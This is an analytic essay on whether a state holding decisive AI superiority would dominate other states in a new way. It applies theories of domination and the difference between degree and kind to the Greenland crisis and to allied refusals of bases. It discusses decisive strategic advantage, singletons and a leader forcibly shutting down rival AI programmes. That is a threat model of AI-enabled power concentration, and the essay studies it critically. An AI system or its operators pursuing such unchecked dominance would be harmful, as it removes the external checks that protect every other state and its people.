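# Would decisive AI superiority change the kind of domination states live under, or only its degree?

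## Domination, hegemony and the checks on a dominant state

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it. Philosophers developed the idea to describe masters and slaves, tyrants and subjects, and men and women under patriarchy. It also fits relations between states, because a strong country can often override a weaker one's choices, though it may go decades without seeing a reason to. Some writers expect that the first state to have artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability will gain this sort of power over all other states at once.

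*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine and quotes adherents who hope for a mild version of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that the United States wait until it has clearly won, then offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that a group of democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting one. He calls the best case an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a rival of its own size.

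Critics object that even a kind AI hegemon would dominate everyone else, because other governments would run their own affairs only as long as it let them. A promise not to interfere would not change this if only the hegemon could enforce it.

According to the existing-order reply to this objection, weaker states already live under a dominant power, find this tolerable, and in many cases have grown rich under it. On this view, AI would give the dominant power more of what it already has, so an AI hegemon would be tolerable too, and anyone who rejects it on grounds of domination should, to be consistent, also reject the order in which Canada, Germany and Japan have lived since 1945.

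Anyone who argues this way accepts that weaker states are dominated and disputes only how bad that is. The third step, that AI would bring more of the same, is the doubtful one. How doubtful it is depends on why the present arrangement is tolerable. If weaker states put up with the hegemon because it is fairly decent, a decent AI hegemon might be tolerable too. But if they put up with it because it cannot easily do its worst, the reply holds only if the same obstacles would still restrain a hegemon with a lead in AI.

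### Domination and interference

Philip Pettit has done the most to develop the modern theory of domination, and in 1997 he named the opposing ideal "freedom as non-domination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* reports his definition, under which a person or group is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The capacity alone therefore reduces freedom, even if nobody uses it. Frank Lovett, the other main theorist, defines domination in *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009) roughly as the arbitrary power that some persons or groups wield over others who depend on them. The three elements of his definition are dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness.

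Suppose a small landlocked country sends all its trade across the territory of a large neighbour. It depends on the neighbour because it cannot afford any other route. Power is unequal because the small country has nothing as important to close in return. The neighbour's power is arbitrary because no court, treaty or ally constrains its decision to shut the border. Suppose also that the border stays open for thirty years. The small country has then been free throughout on the view that Isaiah Berlin made standard, which equates freedom with the absence of interference, but dominated throughout on Pettit's view.

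Suppose next that the country builds a railway to the sea through another country. Taxes go up to pay for the line and goods cost more, so its citizens face more interference than before, this time from their own government. Yet the country has become freer in Pettit's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar argument about a colony that an empire mostly leaves alone. If the colonists win independence and then govern themselves more actively than the empire did, few people would call the change a loss of freedom. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonists were still in servitude, because a power that can make them pay one penny can make them pay their last.

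Interference can also occur without domination. If both countries have accepted an arbitration court, and the court orders the small one to pay damages, it interferes with that country, but under rules the country helped to set and can rely on.

Arbitrary power can be predictable. A slave who learns to read his master's moods will suffer fewer beatings but is still a slave, and a state whose foreign ministry has learned to flatter a powerful president is still dominated. Theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three definitions and objects to all of them: power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it (Lovett), when the people subject to it do not control it (Pettit's later view), or when nothing forces it to follow their interests (his early view). On Lovett's view, a hegemon that reliably followed published trade rules would not hold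 arbitrary power, even if it had written the rules alone. Pettit's later view would also require that the weaker states share control of the rules.

Good intentions are not a remedy for domination under any of the three answers. Pettit and Lovett hold that self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce domination. On Pettit's account, only external checks do, by removing the option of interfering or keeping the powerful from considering it. The encyclopedia describes the aim as making the master less of a master, which is different from making him a better person. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) give a practical reason not to rely on good intentions. A state's intentions can change sharply when its leaders do, and rivals may expect its ambitions to grow as dominance comes within reach.

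The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) collects objections to this theory, two of which bear on the existing-order reply. One is "cheap domination". Keith Dowding observed that some coalition could always stop any given individual from doing something. The same is true of states, since any five medium-sized countries could blockade a sixth. If that possibility amounts to domination, every state is always dominated, and an AI hegemon would add nothing new. Defenders of the theory answer that physical possibility alone is not enough for domination. Lovett counts only groups that have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. Others count only what an agent can do without penalty.

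That answer saves the theory, but it also casts doubt on the reply's first step. If a penalty for interfering reduces the power to interfere, then obstacles in the hegemon's way reduce domination as well as making it bearable. Weaker states today may therefore be much less dominated than the reply assumes.

The other objection is that character matters after all. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children, and doubts that he dominates the white ones. A hegemon that coerces its adversaries and spares its allies resembles that bully, and an ally could reasonably feel safe. But the ally is safe only while it stays in the group the hegemon spares, and the hegemon decides who belongs. Shapiro's example does show that the spared are better off than the attacked, but the spared still have no way to stop the stronger party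 from changing its mind.

### The hegemon and its bargain

A hegemon is a state far stronger than the others that leads or commands them without ruling them directly. Unlike an empire, which appoints governors and collects taxes, a hegemon deals with governments that have their own laws and armies, and gets its way through alliances, markets, loans, threats and occasionally force. The United States has held this position towards most of its allies since the Second World War.

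Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave an unusually frank account of why allies had accepted American hegemony when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. At the time, President Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and pressing to acquire Greenland from Denmark (Global News, *Read the full transcript of Carney's speech to World Economic Forum*). Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, said that countries like his had prospered under what they called the rules-based international order, though they knew the story was partly false. He said that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, trade rules were applied unevenly, and international law was applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused. Countries like Canada went along because the order was predictable and because American hegemony helped to supply things everyone used,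 including open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for ways of settling disputes.

Carney borrowed an image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who wrote in 1978 about a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window each morning. Neither he nor anyone else believes it, but he displays it to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because every shopkeeper does the same. Carney said that Canada had also put the sign in the window.

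In his account, the bargain ended when great powers began to use economic integration as a weapon, with tariffs as leverage and supply chains as weak points to exploit. Sovereignty had once rested on rules, he said, but would now rest on "the ability to withstand pressure". In Lovett's terms, the rules had made American power less arbitrary, and as those rules failed, Canada would have to reduce its dependence instead.

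Carney was asking other governments to join coalitions, so his confidence that coalitions can work is weak evidence that they do. His account of the past deserves more trust because it embarrasses him, since he was admitting, as head of government, that his country had knowingly kept up a fiction. That account partly supports the existing-order reply, because Carney credits the hegemon's services and predictability for the good years and does not claim that anyone could have stopped the hegemon. But a theorist of domination would add that the power to turn integration into a weapon existed throughout those years, and that Canada noticed the domination when the interference started.

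### Four checks

A check is anything other than the hegemon's own goodwill that can deter or prevent it from imposing its will. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Republicanism* (2003) describes life without checks as depending on others' say-so for one's welfare, with no physical or legal recourse against them and no network of friends to call on. There are four main checks between states.

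States balance when they combine or arm against a stronger state, traditionally through alliances and rearmament. "Soft" balancing uses diplomacy, trade and the refusal of help instead of arms. Carney's programme had some of both. He promised to double Canada's defence spending by the end of the decade, joined the European Union's defence procurement scheme, and proposed different coalitions for different issues. He also gave the usual reason that balancing fails, which is that countries that bargain alone with a hegemon do so from weakness and end up competing "to be the most accommodating". All of them would gain from holding out together, but each can hope for better terms by giving in first.

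Exit is a weaker state's ability to leave the relationship without unbearable losses, by turning to other partners or doing without. It is a matter of degree, since a country that sells half its exports to the hegemon can leave more easily than one that sells nine tenths. The option has value even if unused, because a hegemon that pushes too hard risks losing the customer. Carney reported twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, as well as new partnerships with China and Qatar and talks with India and others. He expected allies to diversify as insurance. He admitted that insurance costs money, and that a world in which every country builds its own fortress would be poorer and more fragile.

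The third check is the hegemon's need for things from other states, such as bases, markets, capital, materials, labour and cooperation. It has to leave its suppliers willing, or at least able, to keep supplying them. Carney said Canada can offer energy, critical minerals, an educated population and some of the world's largest pension funds. Havel's example of the greengrocer also applies here. If a system of power lasts because ordinary people keep performing their part in it, then anyone who stops weakens it, and a government that refuses a routine request does the same on a larger scale. The check is weaker when the hegemon can easily replace the help. Carney conceded that great powers "can afford for now to go it alone" because of their markets, armies and leverage.

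The losses a war would bring limit what the hegemon can take by force or credibly threaten to take. Even a small country can inflict casualties on an invader and force it to spend money and years on an occupation. Among nuclear powers the check is far stronger because of the second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, lists the conditions for a second strike that an attacker could try to undermine. The victim's leaders must survive and be willing to retaliate, some of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do damage the attacker cares about. A perfect strike on missiles and submarines would defeat the second condition, and good enough missile defence or shelters would defeat the third. Even when all the conditions hold, the threat of nuclear retaliation deters conquest but does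 little to deter a tariff.

These checks support one another. Balancing depends on exit, because a government that has nowhere else to sell its goods will not stay long in a coalition. Carney made a similar point when he said that countries earn the right to take principled stands by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. Likewise, refusing to supply the hegemon is a more effective check when the refusing state has some protection against being invaded for it.

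### Decisive AI superiority

Decisive AI superiority is a lead in AI that lets one state get its way against any other state or coalition, by every kind of power, and keep that position. The literature calls it a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine smarter than people designs a still smarter one, and so on. Bostrom tied the advantage to a concept he had named earlier, the singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy. According to Pimpale, whoever has a decisive strategic advantage can create a singleton and use it to dictate the future.

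Later writers have tightened the definition in different ways. Patell and Guest adopt a version from a forthcoming work by Coates, which requires the state to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale prefers a test that is easier to apply, under which an actor has the advantage if it has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop.

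For a question about domination, that test has to leave out the will, because domination concerns what a state is able to do. Pimpale has a sensible reason for including it, since a weapon that no government would ever use hardly counts as an advantage. But if the definition included the will, a hegemon too scrupulous to use its power would have none, and the definition alone would remove the objection to a kind AI hegemon. Bostrom's usage suits the question better because it separates ability from willingness.

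The definition sets two conditions that are hard to meet, breadth and duration. A state with unmatched cyber weapons that still has to buy its chips abroad has a large lead, but others can exploit that dependence. The lead must also last. According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up; the leader could then make its position permanent by forcibly shutting down every other programme. If progress is slower, or if secrets leak, several projects may advance side by side, with the leader only a year or two ahead.

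When a state's lead is temporary, even if it is huge, weaker states can hope to catch up, and the leader has reason to fear how they will treat it once they do. Patell and Guest point out that states hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which requires that the others will have chances to respond later. They also note that rivals who expect a lead to pass need reassurance only until it does. Decisive superiority has no such end date, so the hegemon need not moderate its conduct now to protect its later position. It is uncertain whether any state could attain such superiority, and Patell and Guest are doubtful, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below a disastrous level.

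### Degree, threshold and kind

The existing-order reply depends on the claim that AI hegemony would differ from present hegemony only in degree. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler offered a way to test such claims in a 1967 book on whether human beings differ in kind from other animals. He restated the distinction some twenty years later in *Intellect*, a chapter since reprinted (Adler 2020). In one of his examples, two runways differ in degree if both have length but one has more of it. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether.

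There are two types of difference in kind. The type that matters most here is the threshold difference, which Adler calls "superficial". It appears when a difference of degree passes a critical point. People can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe steam, but a difference of degree, how fast the molecules move, explains these differences. A radical difference in kind has no underlying difference of degree that explains it. Adler hesitated to give any example from nature because he suspected that somebody would find a hidden difference of degree in it. The difference between odd and even numbers is a safer example, because there is no critical size at which numbers become even.

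Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a critique of the book by a philosopher at the RAND Corporation, puts the threshold case in symbols. In slightly simplified form, let P be a property that comes in degrees, N a critical value of P, and Q a property that a thing either has or lacks. Then x and y differ by a threshold when P(x) ≥ N > P(y) and this fact explains why x has Q and y does not. Here P is the size of one state's lead over all the others, and Q is the property of facing no effective check, meaning that no state or coalition can do the hegemon serious harm for imposing its will. Retaliation shows how such a threshold could arise. As a state's lead grows, the harm it must expect from retaliation if it attacks might shrink gradually, from certain ruin to likely ruin to a small risk of losing one city. At some point the expected harm would be low enough for its government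 to accept, and the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

Adler's scheme also guards against mistakes on both sides of the dispute. He recognised that a difference of degree can look like a difference in kind when the gap is very wide and no examples lie in between. An AI lead larger than any in history would look wholly new for that reason, but its size alone would not prove a difference in kind. A critic has to name the property that appears or disappears and show that the lead explains it. Adler also remarks that one such property is enough, and that things which differ in kind may still differ by degree in many other ways. So a defender of AI supremacy who lists ten respects in which an AI hegemon would resemble the present one, with somewhat more money, more ships or better intelligence, has not ruled out a difference in kind in some other respect.

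Economos objected that, by Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. If every property counts, any two objects differ radically in kind simply because they occupy different places. The distinction is therefore trivial unless it is restricted to relevant properties. That criticism is fair, so whoever applies the test to hegemony must pick the relevant property beforehand and say why it matters. The presence or absence of effective checks is a defensible choice, since on Pettit's account external checks are what reduce domination.

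*The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (Adler 2007), the reprint of a lecture from August 1967, comes close to this subject. Adler imagines a future in which overpopulation has become unbearable and "a global monopoly of authorized force" has passed to an elite of scientists and technologists who control incredibly powerful machines. He asks what would then be wrong in principle with the elite deciding to exterminate the lower half of humanity. He thinks the answer depends on all people being equal as persons, and that this equality loses its basis if humans differ from animals only in degree. Many philosophers would reject the second claim. But in his scenario the wrongness of the act is also the only thing that could stop the elite, because everyone else has no means of resistance.

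### What to ask of each case

Real cases in which a dominant state pressured weaker ones show what the checks can do, and we can compare them by asking the same three questions about each.

An account of which checks worked has to exclude the hegemon's own scruples, which are not a check in the sense used here, and allow for checks that existed but that nobody used. Where a hegemon backed down, several causes usually acted together, and domestic opposition or a change of plan may have mattered more than anything the weaker state did.

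A check may stop the hegemon from acting, delay it, or only make the action more burdensome without preventing it. A delay can help a state a great deal if it expects its position to improve, but very little if it does not.

The last question is what decisive AI superiority would have changed. To answer it, we can hold the hegemon's aims fixed, change only its means, and ask whether each check that worked would still have given the hegemon something to lose. This means asking whether it would still have needed the base, feared the missile or missed access to the market. An answer that relies on the hegemon becoming crueller or kinder is about its character, which the existing-order reply already assumes is decent.

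## The Greenland crisis of 2026

Greenland is a self-governing territory of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 56,000 inhabitants, most of them Inuit. Denmark runs its defence, and both Denmark and the United States belong to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), whose members promise to defend one another. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump tried to make Denmark give up the island, but Denmark kept it. American forces could have occupied Greenland, so something other than Danish military strength must explain the outcome.

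The United States had little military reason to own Greenland. A 1951 defence agreement already allowed it to build bases across the island, and it ran more than a dozen there during the Cold War before closing all but one, now called Pituffik Space Base. Mikkel Runge Olesen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, said in Fortune (2026) that Danes and Greenlanders had tended to treat American requests with goodwill. Trump still wanted ownership, which he said in January 2026 was "psychologically needed for success". The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026) contrasts that remark with the much more limited agreement he signed in September.

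### From the demand to the settlement

Trump had proposed buying Greenland in his first term. After his re-election he called owning it an absolute necessity, and in January 2025 he declined to rule out economic or military force. Denmark refused to sell but kept cooperating on everything else. In June 2025 its parliament voted by 94 to 11 to allow American bases in Denmark proper. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, told members that Denmark could end the arrangement if the United States tried to annex Greenland, according to the Associated Press' *Denmark greenlights US military bases on Danish soil* (2025).

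The pressure peaked in January 2026, when Trump again refused to rule out force and said that he might have to choose between Greenland and NATO. On 14 January the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers held talks in Washington. *Denmark and Greenland agree to form working group over the future* (Burrows, Ciobanu and Finley, 2026) reported little progress beyond the agreement to form the group. That week Denmark and several European allies began sending soldiers to Greenland for an exercise called Arctic Endurance. Officially the exercise concerned Russia, but Danish government sources later described it as a tripwire, a force too small to stop an invasion but large enough to make the invader fight the soldiers of several countries.

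On 17 January Trump threatened that unless he got the island, he would impose a 10% tariff from 1 February, rising to 25% in June, on eight of the countries that had sent troops: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. European politicians suspended approval of a trade deal with the United States. When American markets reopened on 20 January after a long weekend, the S&P 500 fell about 2%. The next day, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said he would not use force. A few hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariff threat and announced the "framework of a future deal".

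The deal took eight more months. In late January, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026), Washington wanted to remove every limit on its military presence, including its duty to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes. In July Trump was still saying the island would be better off under American control. The three governments signed it on 22 September.

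The United States received less than it had asked for. In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, the official text, the parties reaffirm Danish sovereignty and allow the United States to expand Pituffik and open two more defence areas, at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. The United States may propose others, but their details require mutual agreement, and any proposal that officials cannot settle within 90 days goes to deputy ministers and then ministers. Grieshaber (2026), in *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, adds that no state outside NATO may set up military installations in Greenland. The pact has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent. As The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026) notes, it contains nothing on American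 mining interests, although Trump had named minerals as one of his aims.

Trump exaggerated when he claimed that adversaries could no longer make sensitive investments in Greenland without written American approval, but he was partly right. Mondaq's *Investments In Greenland* explains that investors from outside the European Union (EU), NATO and its partner countries may not gain control or significant influence in sensitive sectors, such as critical infrastructure and resource extraction, if this could threaten security. Greenland will screen investments under its own law. An exception requires all three governments to agree that an investment is harmless, so the United States can block any exception.

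Greenland gave up the most. If it becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the pact, so independence would now do much less to free it from American power. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes, with seven abstentions. All seven came from Naleraq, a pro-independence party that had been the most pro-American in the country. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Duński parlament zdecydował w sprawie Grenlandii. Chodzi o umowę z USA*, the party now called the deal bad for Greenlanders. Others were proud that Greenland had signed in its own name. Libnanews' *Greenland* (2026) reported that the Danish parliament also approved the agreement on 19 November, by 109 votes to none, which left only a formal notification to Washington.

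Most commentators think the threats gained the United States little. Svendsen (2026), in *Trump's Greenland Deal*, judges that it could have had most of these gains without coercion. The Week's *Greenland deal* collects a wider range of verdicts. The Economist gave Trump credit for making it easier to keep China and Russia out. The Wall Street Journal saw a hedge against Greenlandic independence, but asked whether the bullying had been necessary. The American Conservative's *Is the Greenland Deal a Win?* agrees that any president could have had the concessions by asking for them, but counts Europe's fright as a gain, because Europeans now know that they can no longer rely on America to defend them.

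### Which pressures worked

Trump dropped his threats of force and tariffs within hours of each other, after a week of pressure from investors, European governments and members of Congress. He said he did so because he had secured the framework of a deal, but any of these groups could also have influenced his decision.

Of the possible reasons Trump backed down, pressure from investors has the best evidence. A Reuters report in Japan Today said that the fall in share prices was the sharpest in three months and that Trump acknowledged the markets' discomfort in the same speech in which he ruled out force. The S&P 500 rose 1.2% that day. In April 2025 he had also paused most of his new worldwide tariffs after a week of heavy selling in shares and government bonds. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Japanese government bonds had plunged on 20 January for domestic reasons,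 and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed them for part of the trouble. Investors were also reacting to the prospect of a trade war, and they would have had less reason to sell if they had expected Europe to submit. Some of the credit that commentators give to markets therefore belongs to the Europeans.

European investors, who hold trillions of dollars in American shares and bonds, could have sold some to put pressure on the United States, but few tried. The best-known seller, the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, announced that it would sell about $100 million in American government bonds, a trivial sum in that market, and gave the state of American public finances as its main reason.

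The EU had two ways to retaliate. The first was tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had approved in 2025 and then suspended. The threat was credible because the tariffs would take effect in early February unless governments agreed to stop them. The second was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU respond to economic blackmail by restricting a country's trade, services, investment or access to public contracts. President Macron of France wanted to use it, but the EU had never done so, and the procedure takes months and needs the support of a large majority of member states, several of which were reluctant. Only the freeze on the trade deal had taken effect by 21 January, and all it denied American exporters was the future benefit of lower European tariffs.

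Analysts disagree most about what the troops achieved. If Trump was considering an invasion, the tripwire force gave him a reason not to order one, since American soldiers would have had to shoot at or capture allied ones. The Irish Times found no evidence that he ever seriously considered it. If he never did, the troops deterred nothing, and their first effect was to provoke the tariffs. They may have helped indirectly, by showing that Denmark would not have to bargain alone. Carney's complaint that countries negotiating singly with a hegemon compete to accommodate it did not apply that week.

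Members of both parties in Congress objected. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, called the threats completely inappropriate, and a bipartisan delegation travelled to Copenhagen. In a YouGov poll, 8% of Americans supported an invasion and 73% opposed it. But Congress passed no law forbidding an invasion in those weeks. Its real power was over funding, since a purchase would have needed money from Congress, which Trump never requested.

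The courts acted too late to explain Trump's retreat. He had based many of his tariffs on a 1977 emergency-powers law, and when he retreated the Supreme Court was still considering whether that law allowed tariffs. On 20 February the court ruled that it did not. Trump turned the same day to another statute, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days and makes it hard to single out particular countries, so after the ruling he could not easily have repeated his threat of 17 January.

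These pressures made it harder for Trump to continue, and Rutte and later the negotiators made it easy for him to stop. The Irish Times reported that diplomats spent months on the language, waited for a good moment to show it to Trump, and hoped to give him enough to boast about, even though much of the text was implicit in the 1951 agreement. They were still nervous, because he had announced changes to a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia the day after the United States signed it. They also conceded that nobody knew whether he had permanently given up on owning Greenland. Denmark had kept its territory, but its officials were still managing Trump's moods, which is close to what theorists of domination mean by dependence on another's will.

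### The trade deal of July 2025

Six months before the Greenland crisis, the same European countries had given way to Trump over tariffs. He had threatened the EU with a 30% tariff from 1 August 2025. On 27 July, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, accepted 15% on most European exports, several times the average rate before he returned to office. The EU agreed to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods and did not retaliate. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy and that European companies would invest $600 billion in the United States, although it could not make them do so.

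The Anti-Coercion Instrument was already law in July and the €93 billion list was ready, but the EU used neither, partly because the tariffs hurt member states unequally. German carmakers faced a rate of 27.5% and gained from a cut to 15%, while other exporters had more to lose from a deal on those terms than from holding out. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the deal was also about security and Ukraine. European governments feared that a trade war would lose them American help against Russia, which they could not get elsewhere. Investors did not help the EU either, since American share prices stood near record highs and the threat did not frighten them.

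The checks that protected Danish territory did not stop the United States from taxing most of Europe's exports to America. European governments united against the demand for land because it threatened each one's idea of its own borders, but the demand for money divided them, and Washington could set it just below the level they would fight over. Defenders of the existing-order reply can fairly cite July 2025 as evidence that weaker states already put up with a good deal of imposition. But the United States was still restrained in the rate it set, settling for 15% instead of 30% partly because Europe could still have hurt it.

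### Why states seldom balance a hegemon

Political scientists have argued for decades about why so few states balanced against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the classic reason to expect balancing. No authority above states can protect them, so they must look after themselves, and the strongest state is most able to harm them. Weaker states that are free to choose therefore tend to join the weaker side. No coalition formed against the United States in the 1990s. Waltz replied that his theory predicted a new balance but not when it would come.

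William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that other states would not soon balance against the United States. It led in military, economic and technological power at once, which no leading state had done in modern history, and oceans separated it from any state strong enough to challenge it. A country such as China or Russia that armed itself to match America would first alarm its neighbours, who would turn to America for help. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth (2008), in *World Out of Balance*, added that states can combine against a power that is still rising towards dominance, but only up to a threshold. Once its lead passes a certain size, a counter-coalition becomes so expensive, and so vulnerable to members who leave the cost to others, that balancing stops.

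This is a threshold difference in Adler's sense. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, hard balancing against the United States had disappeared long before anyone worried about an AI hegemon, so a lead in AI could not remove it. That supports the existing-order reply for alliances and armies. It also makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that trade, retaliation or deterrence have thresholds of their own, at larger gaps in power.

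Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) argues that states found a substitute for military balancing. After the United States adopted a doctrine of preventive war and invaded Iraq, other governments tried to delay and frustrate it without confronting it militarily. The paper lists four methods: denying it the use of their territory, including bases; tying it up in international institutions; building economic ties that leave it out; and signalling that they might join a stronger coalition later. Brooks and Wohlforth replied the same year that governments do such things for many ordinary reasons, such as commercial interest or domestic votes, and that the concept explains nothing if every disagreement counts as soft balancing.

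The Greenland crisis is better evidence for Pape than the Iraq war was, because the ordinary explanations are weaker. Denmark and its partners had no commercial interest in sending soldiers to the Arctic in January and stood to lose money by it. The economic measures on Pape's list also appeared. In September the EU signed a joint declaration with Denmark and Greenland and announced a €200 million package for the island, with plans for European mining projects there, as Mondaq's *The Greenland Deal* describes. EU governments also asked for a plan to make the EU's mutual defence clause work. United24 Media notes that the clause has little military structure behind it. The Indian Express' *US-Denmark Greenland standoff ends. But NATO has paid a price* connects the crisis with Canada's wish for some form of associate membership of the EU.

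American power had hardly changed since 2024, so Waltz's theory does not explain the timing of these events. Stephen Walt's theory explains it better. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that states balance against threats, which depend on a state's conduct and distance as well as its strength. For most of the period since 1945, Europeans did not see the United States as a threat. In its assessment before the crisis peaked, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service named the United States as a possible threat for the first time.

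Brooks and Wohlforth can still point out that no European state left NATO or formed an alliance against the United States, and that the crisis ended with Denmark and Greenland agreeing to let the United States open more bases on the island. Much of Europe's rearmament is aimed at Russia and is also what Washington had been demanding. Europe did resist, but only on one issue and for a few weeks.

### What a decisive lead in AI would have changed

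Suppose the United States had held decisive AI superiority during the crisis and Trump had wanted Greenland just as much. The military balance on the island would hardly have mattered more than it did, since America could have taken it anyway. But AI superiority could have changed the consequences. European tariffs hurt because American companies sell in Europe, and a break with NATO would harm Washington because it still needs allied bases, intelligence and soldiers. A hegemon that could do without European markets and allied support would have lost little by ignoring the tripwire force. It might also have disarmed the soldiers there without killing anyone, avoiding the scenes that would have turned its own public against it.

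Share prices would also have been a weaker warning if investors no longer expected European retaliation to do damage. It is uncertain whether AI-driven growth could free the United States from foreign markets and capital, and the pressure in January depended on the country still needing them. The same holds for the tariff of July 2025, because a hegemon with nothing to fear from a trade war would have had no reason to stop at 15%.

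A lead over other countries does not by itself weaken Congress, the courts or American voters. A president with decisive AI superiority would still have needed Congress to pay for Greenland and would still have faced an election in November. However, many of the objections in Washington drew on the outside checks. Members of Congress could say that seizing the island would destroy NATO, and that argument would lose force if the United States no longer needed the alliance. The Supreme Court's ruling depended much less on Europe's strength, since the justices were interpreting an American statute. Denmark benefited from the ruling but had no say in it, and Congress could change the statute whenever it chose.

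## Allies that refused their bases

The United States wanted to own Greenland, but more often it needs only to use allied territory. Its forces fight far from home, and other governments control many of the ports, runways and air routes they use. Because the United States needs this access, allies can check its power by refusing it. Refusing the use of territory is also the first method on Pape's list of soft balancing. Turkey did this in 2003 and Spain in 2026, each while the United States was starting a war, but both wars went ahead.

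### Turkey in 2003

The American plan for invading Iraq called for a main attack from Kuwait in the south and a second from Turkey in the north. The heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division would land at Turkish ports and drive to the Iraqi border. After months of bargaining, the Turkish government asked parliament to admit up to 62,000 American troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters for six months. Washington offered about $6 billion in grants and around $20 billion in loan guarantees, a large sum for a country still recovering from a banking crisis. A large majority of Turks opposed the war.

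On 1 March 2003, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against it and 19 abstained. The motion failed by three votes because the Turkish constitution requires a majority of the deputies present, which that day meant 267 of 533. The government supported the motion and its party held almost two thirds of the seats, but many of its own deputies rebelled.

Ships carrying the division's equipment waited off the Turkish coast for weeks and then sailed through the Suez Canal to Kuwait. The division entered Iraq in April, after Baghdad had fallen. In the division's place, about a thousand American paratroopers flew from Aviano air base in Italy and jumped into northern Iraq on 26 March, where they joined special forces and Kurdish fighters. Turkey had opened its airspace to American military aircraft six days earlier. The invaders thus made up for the loss of Turkish territory by using an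 Italian base and Turkish airspace.

The vote neither stopped the invasion nor delayed it much, and Iraq's government collapsed within three weeks. It is harder to say how much the vote hurt the American war effort. In 2005 Donald Rumsfeld, the American secretary of defence, blamed the missing northern front for part of the insurgency, saying it had let loyalists of the old government escape capture. He had an interest in that explanation, since critics blamed him for sending too few troops. Tommy Franks, the general who commanded the invasion, claimed that the waiting ships had helped by keeping Iraqi divisions in the north to meet an attack that never came. It is certain, though, that the United States spent weeks moving a division around Arabia and had mostly light forces in the north when the Iraqi army dissolved.

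Turkey lost the aid package and much of its influence in northern Iraq, where the Kurds became Washington's main partners. But Congress still approved $1 billion in grants for Turkey that April, and there was no wider punishment because the United States needed Turkey too much. In October 2007 Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, urged Congress to drop a resolution recognising the Armenian genocide, which the Turkish government opposed, and said that about 70% of American air cargo for Iraq passed through Turkey.

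### Spain and Britain in 2026

American forces have used bases in southern Spain since 1953, chiefly the naval station at Rota and the air base at Morón. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the Spanish government refused to let them use either base for the campaign. It accepted only activities consistent with the United Nations Charter, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Threatens to Halt All Trade with Spain*. It later restricted its airspace. Reuters reported in *Trump says US will cut all trade with Spain after Iran war refusal* (2026) that the Americans moved 15 aircraft, including refueling tankers, out of the two bases. At least seven went to Ramstein, an American air base in Germany.

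On 3 March Trump said he would cut off all trade with Spain. The Insider's *Трамп объявил о полном торговом бойкоте Испании* also reported his remark that American forces could fly in and use the bases if they wanted, and that nobody would tell them not to. The next day his press secretary announced that Spain had agreed to cooperate. The Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied it, and KIOS's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* quotes her saying Spain would not authorise the use of the bases "for these military actions".

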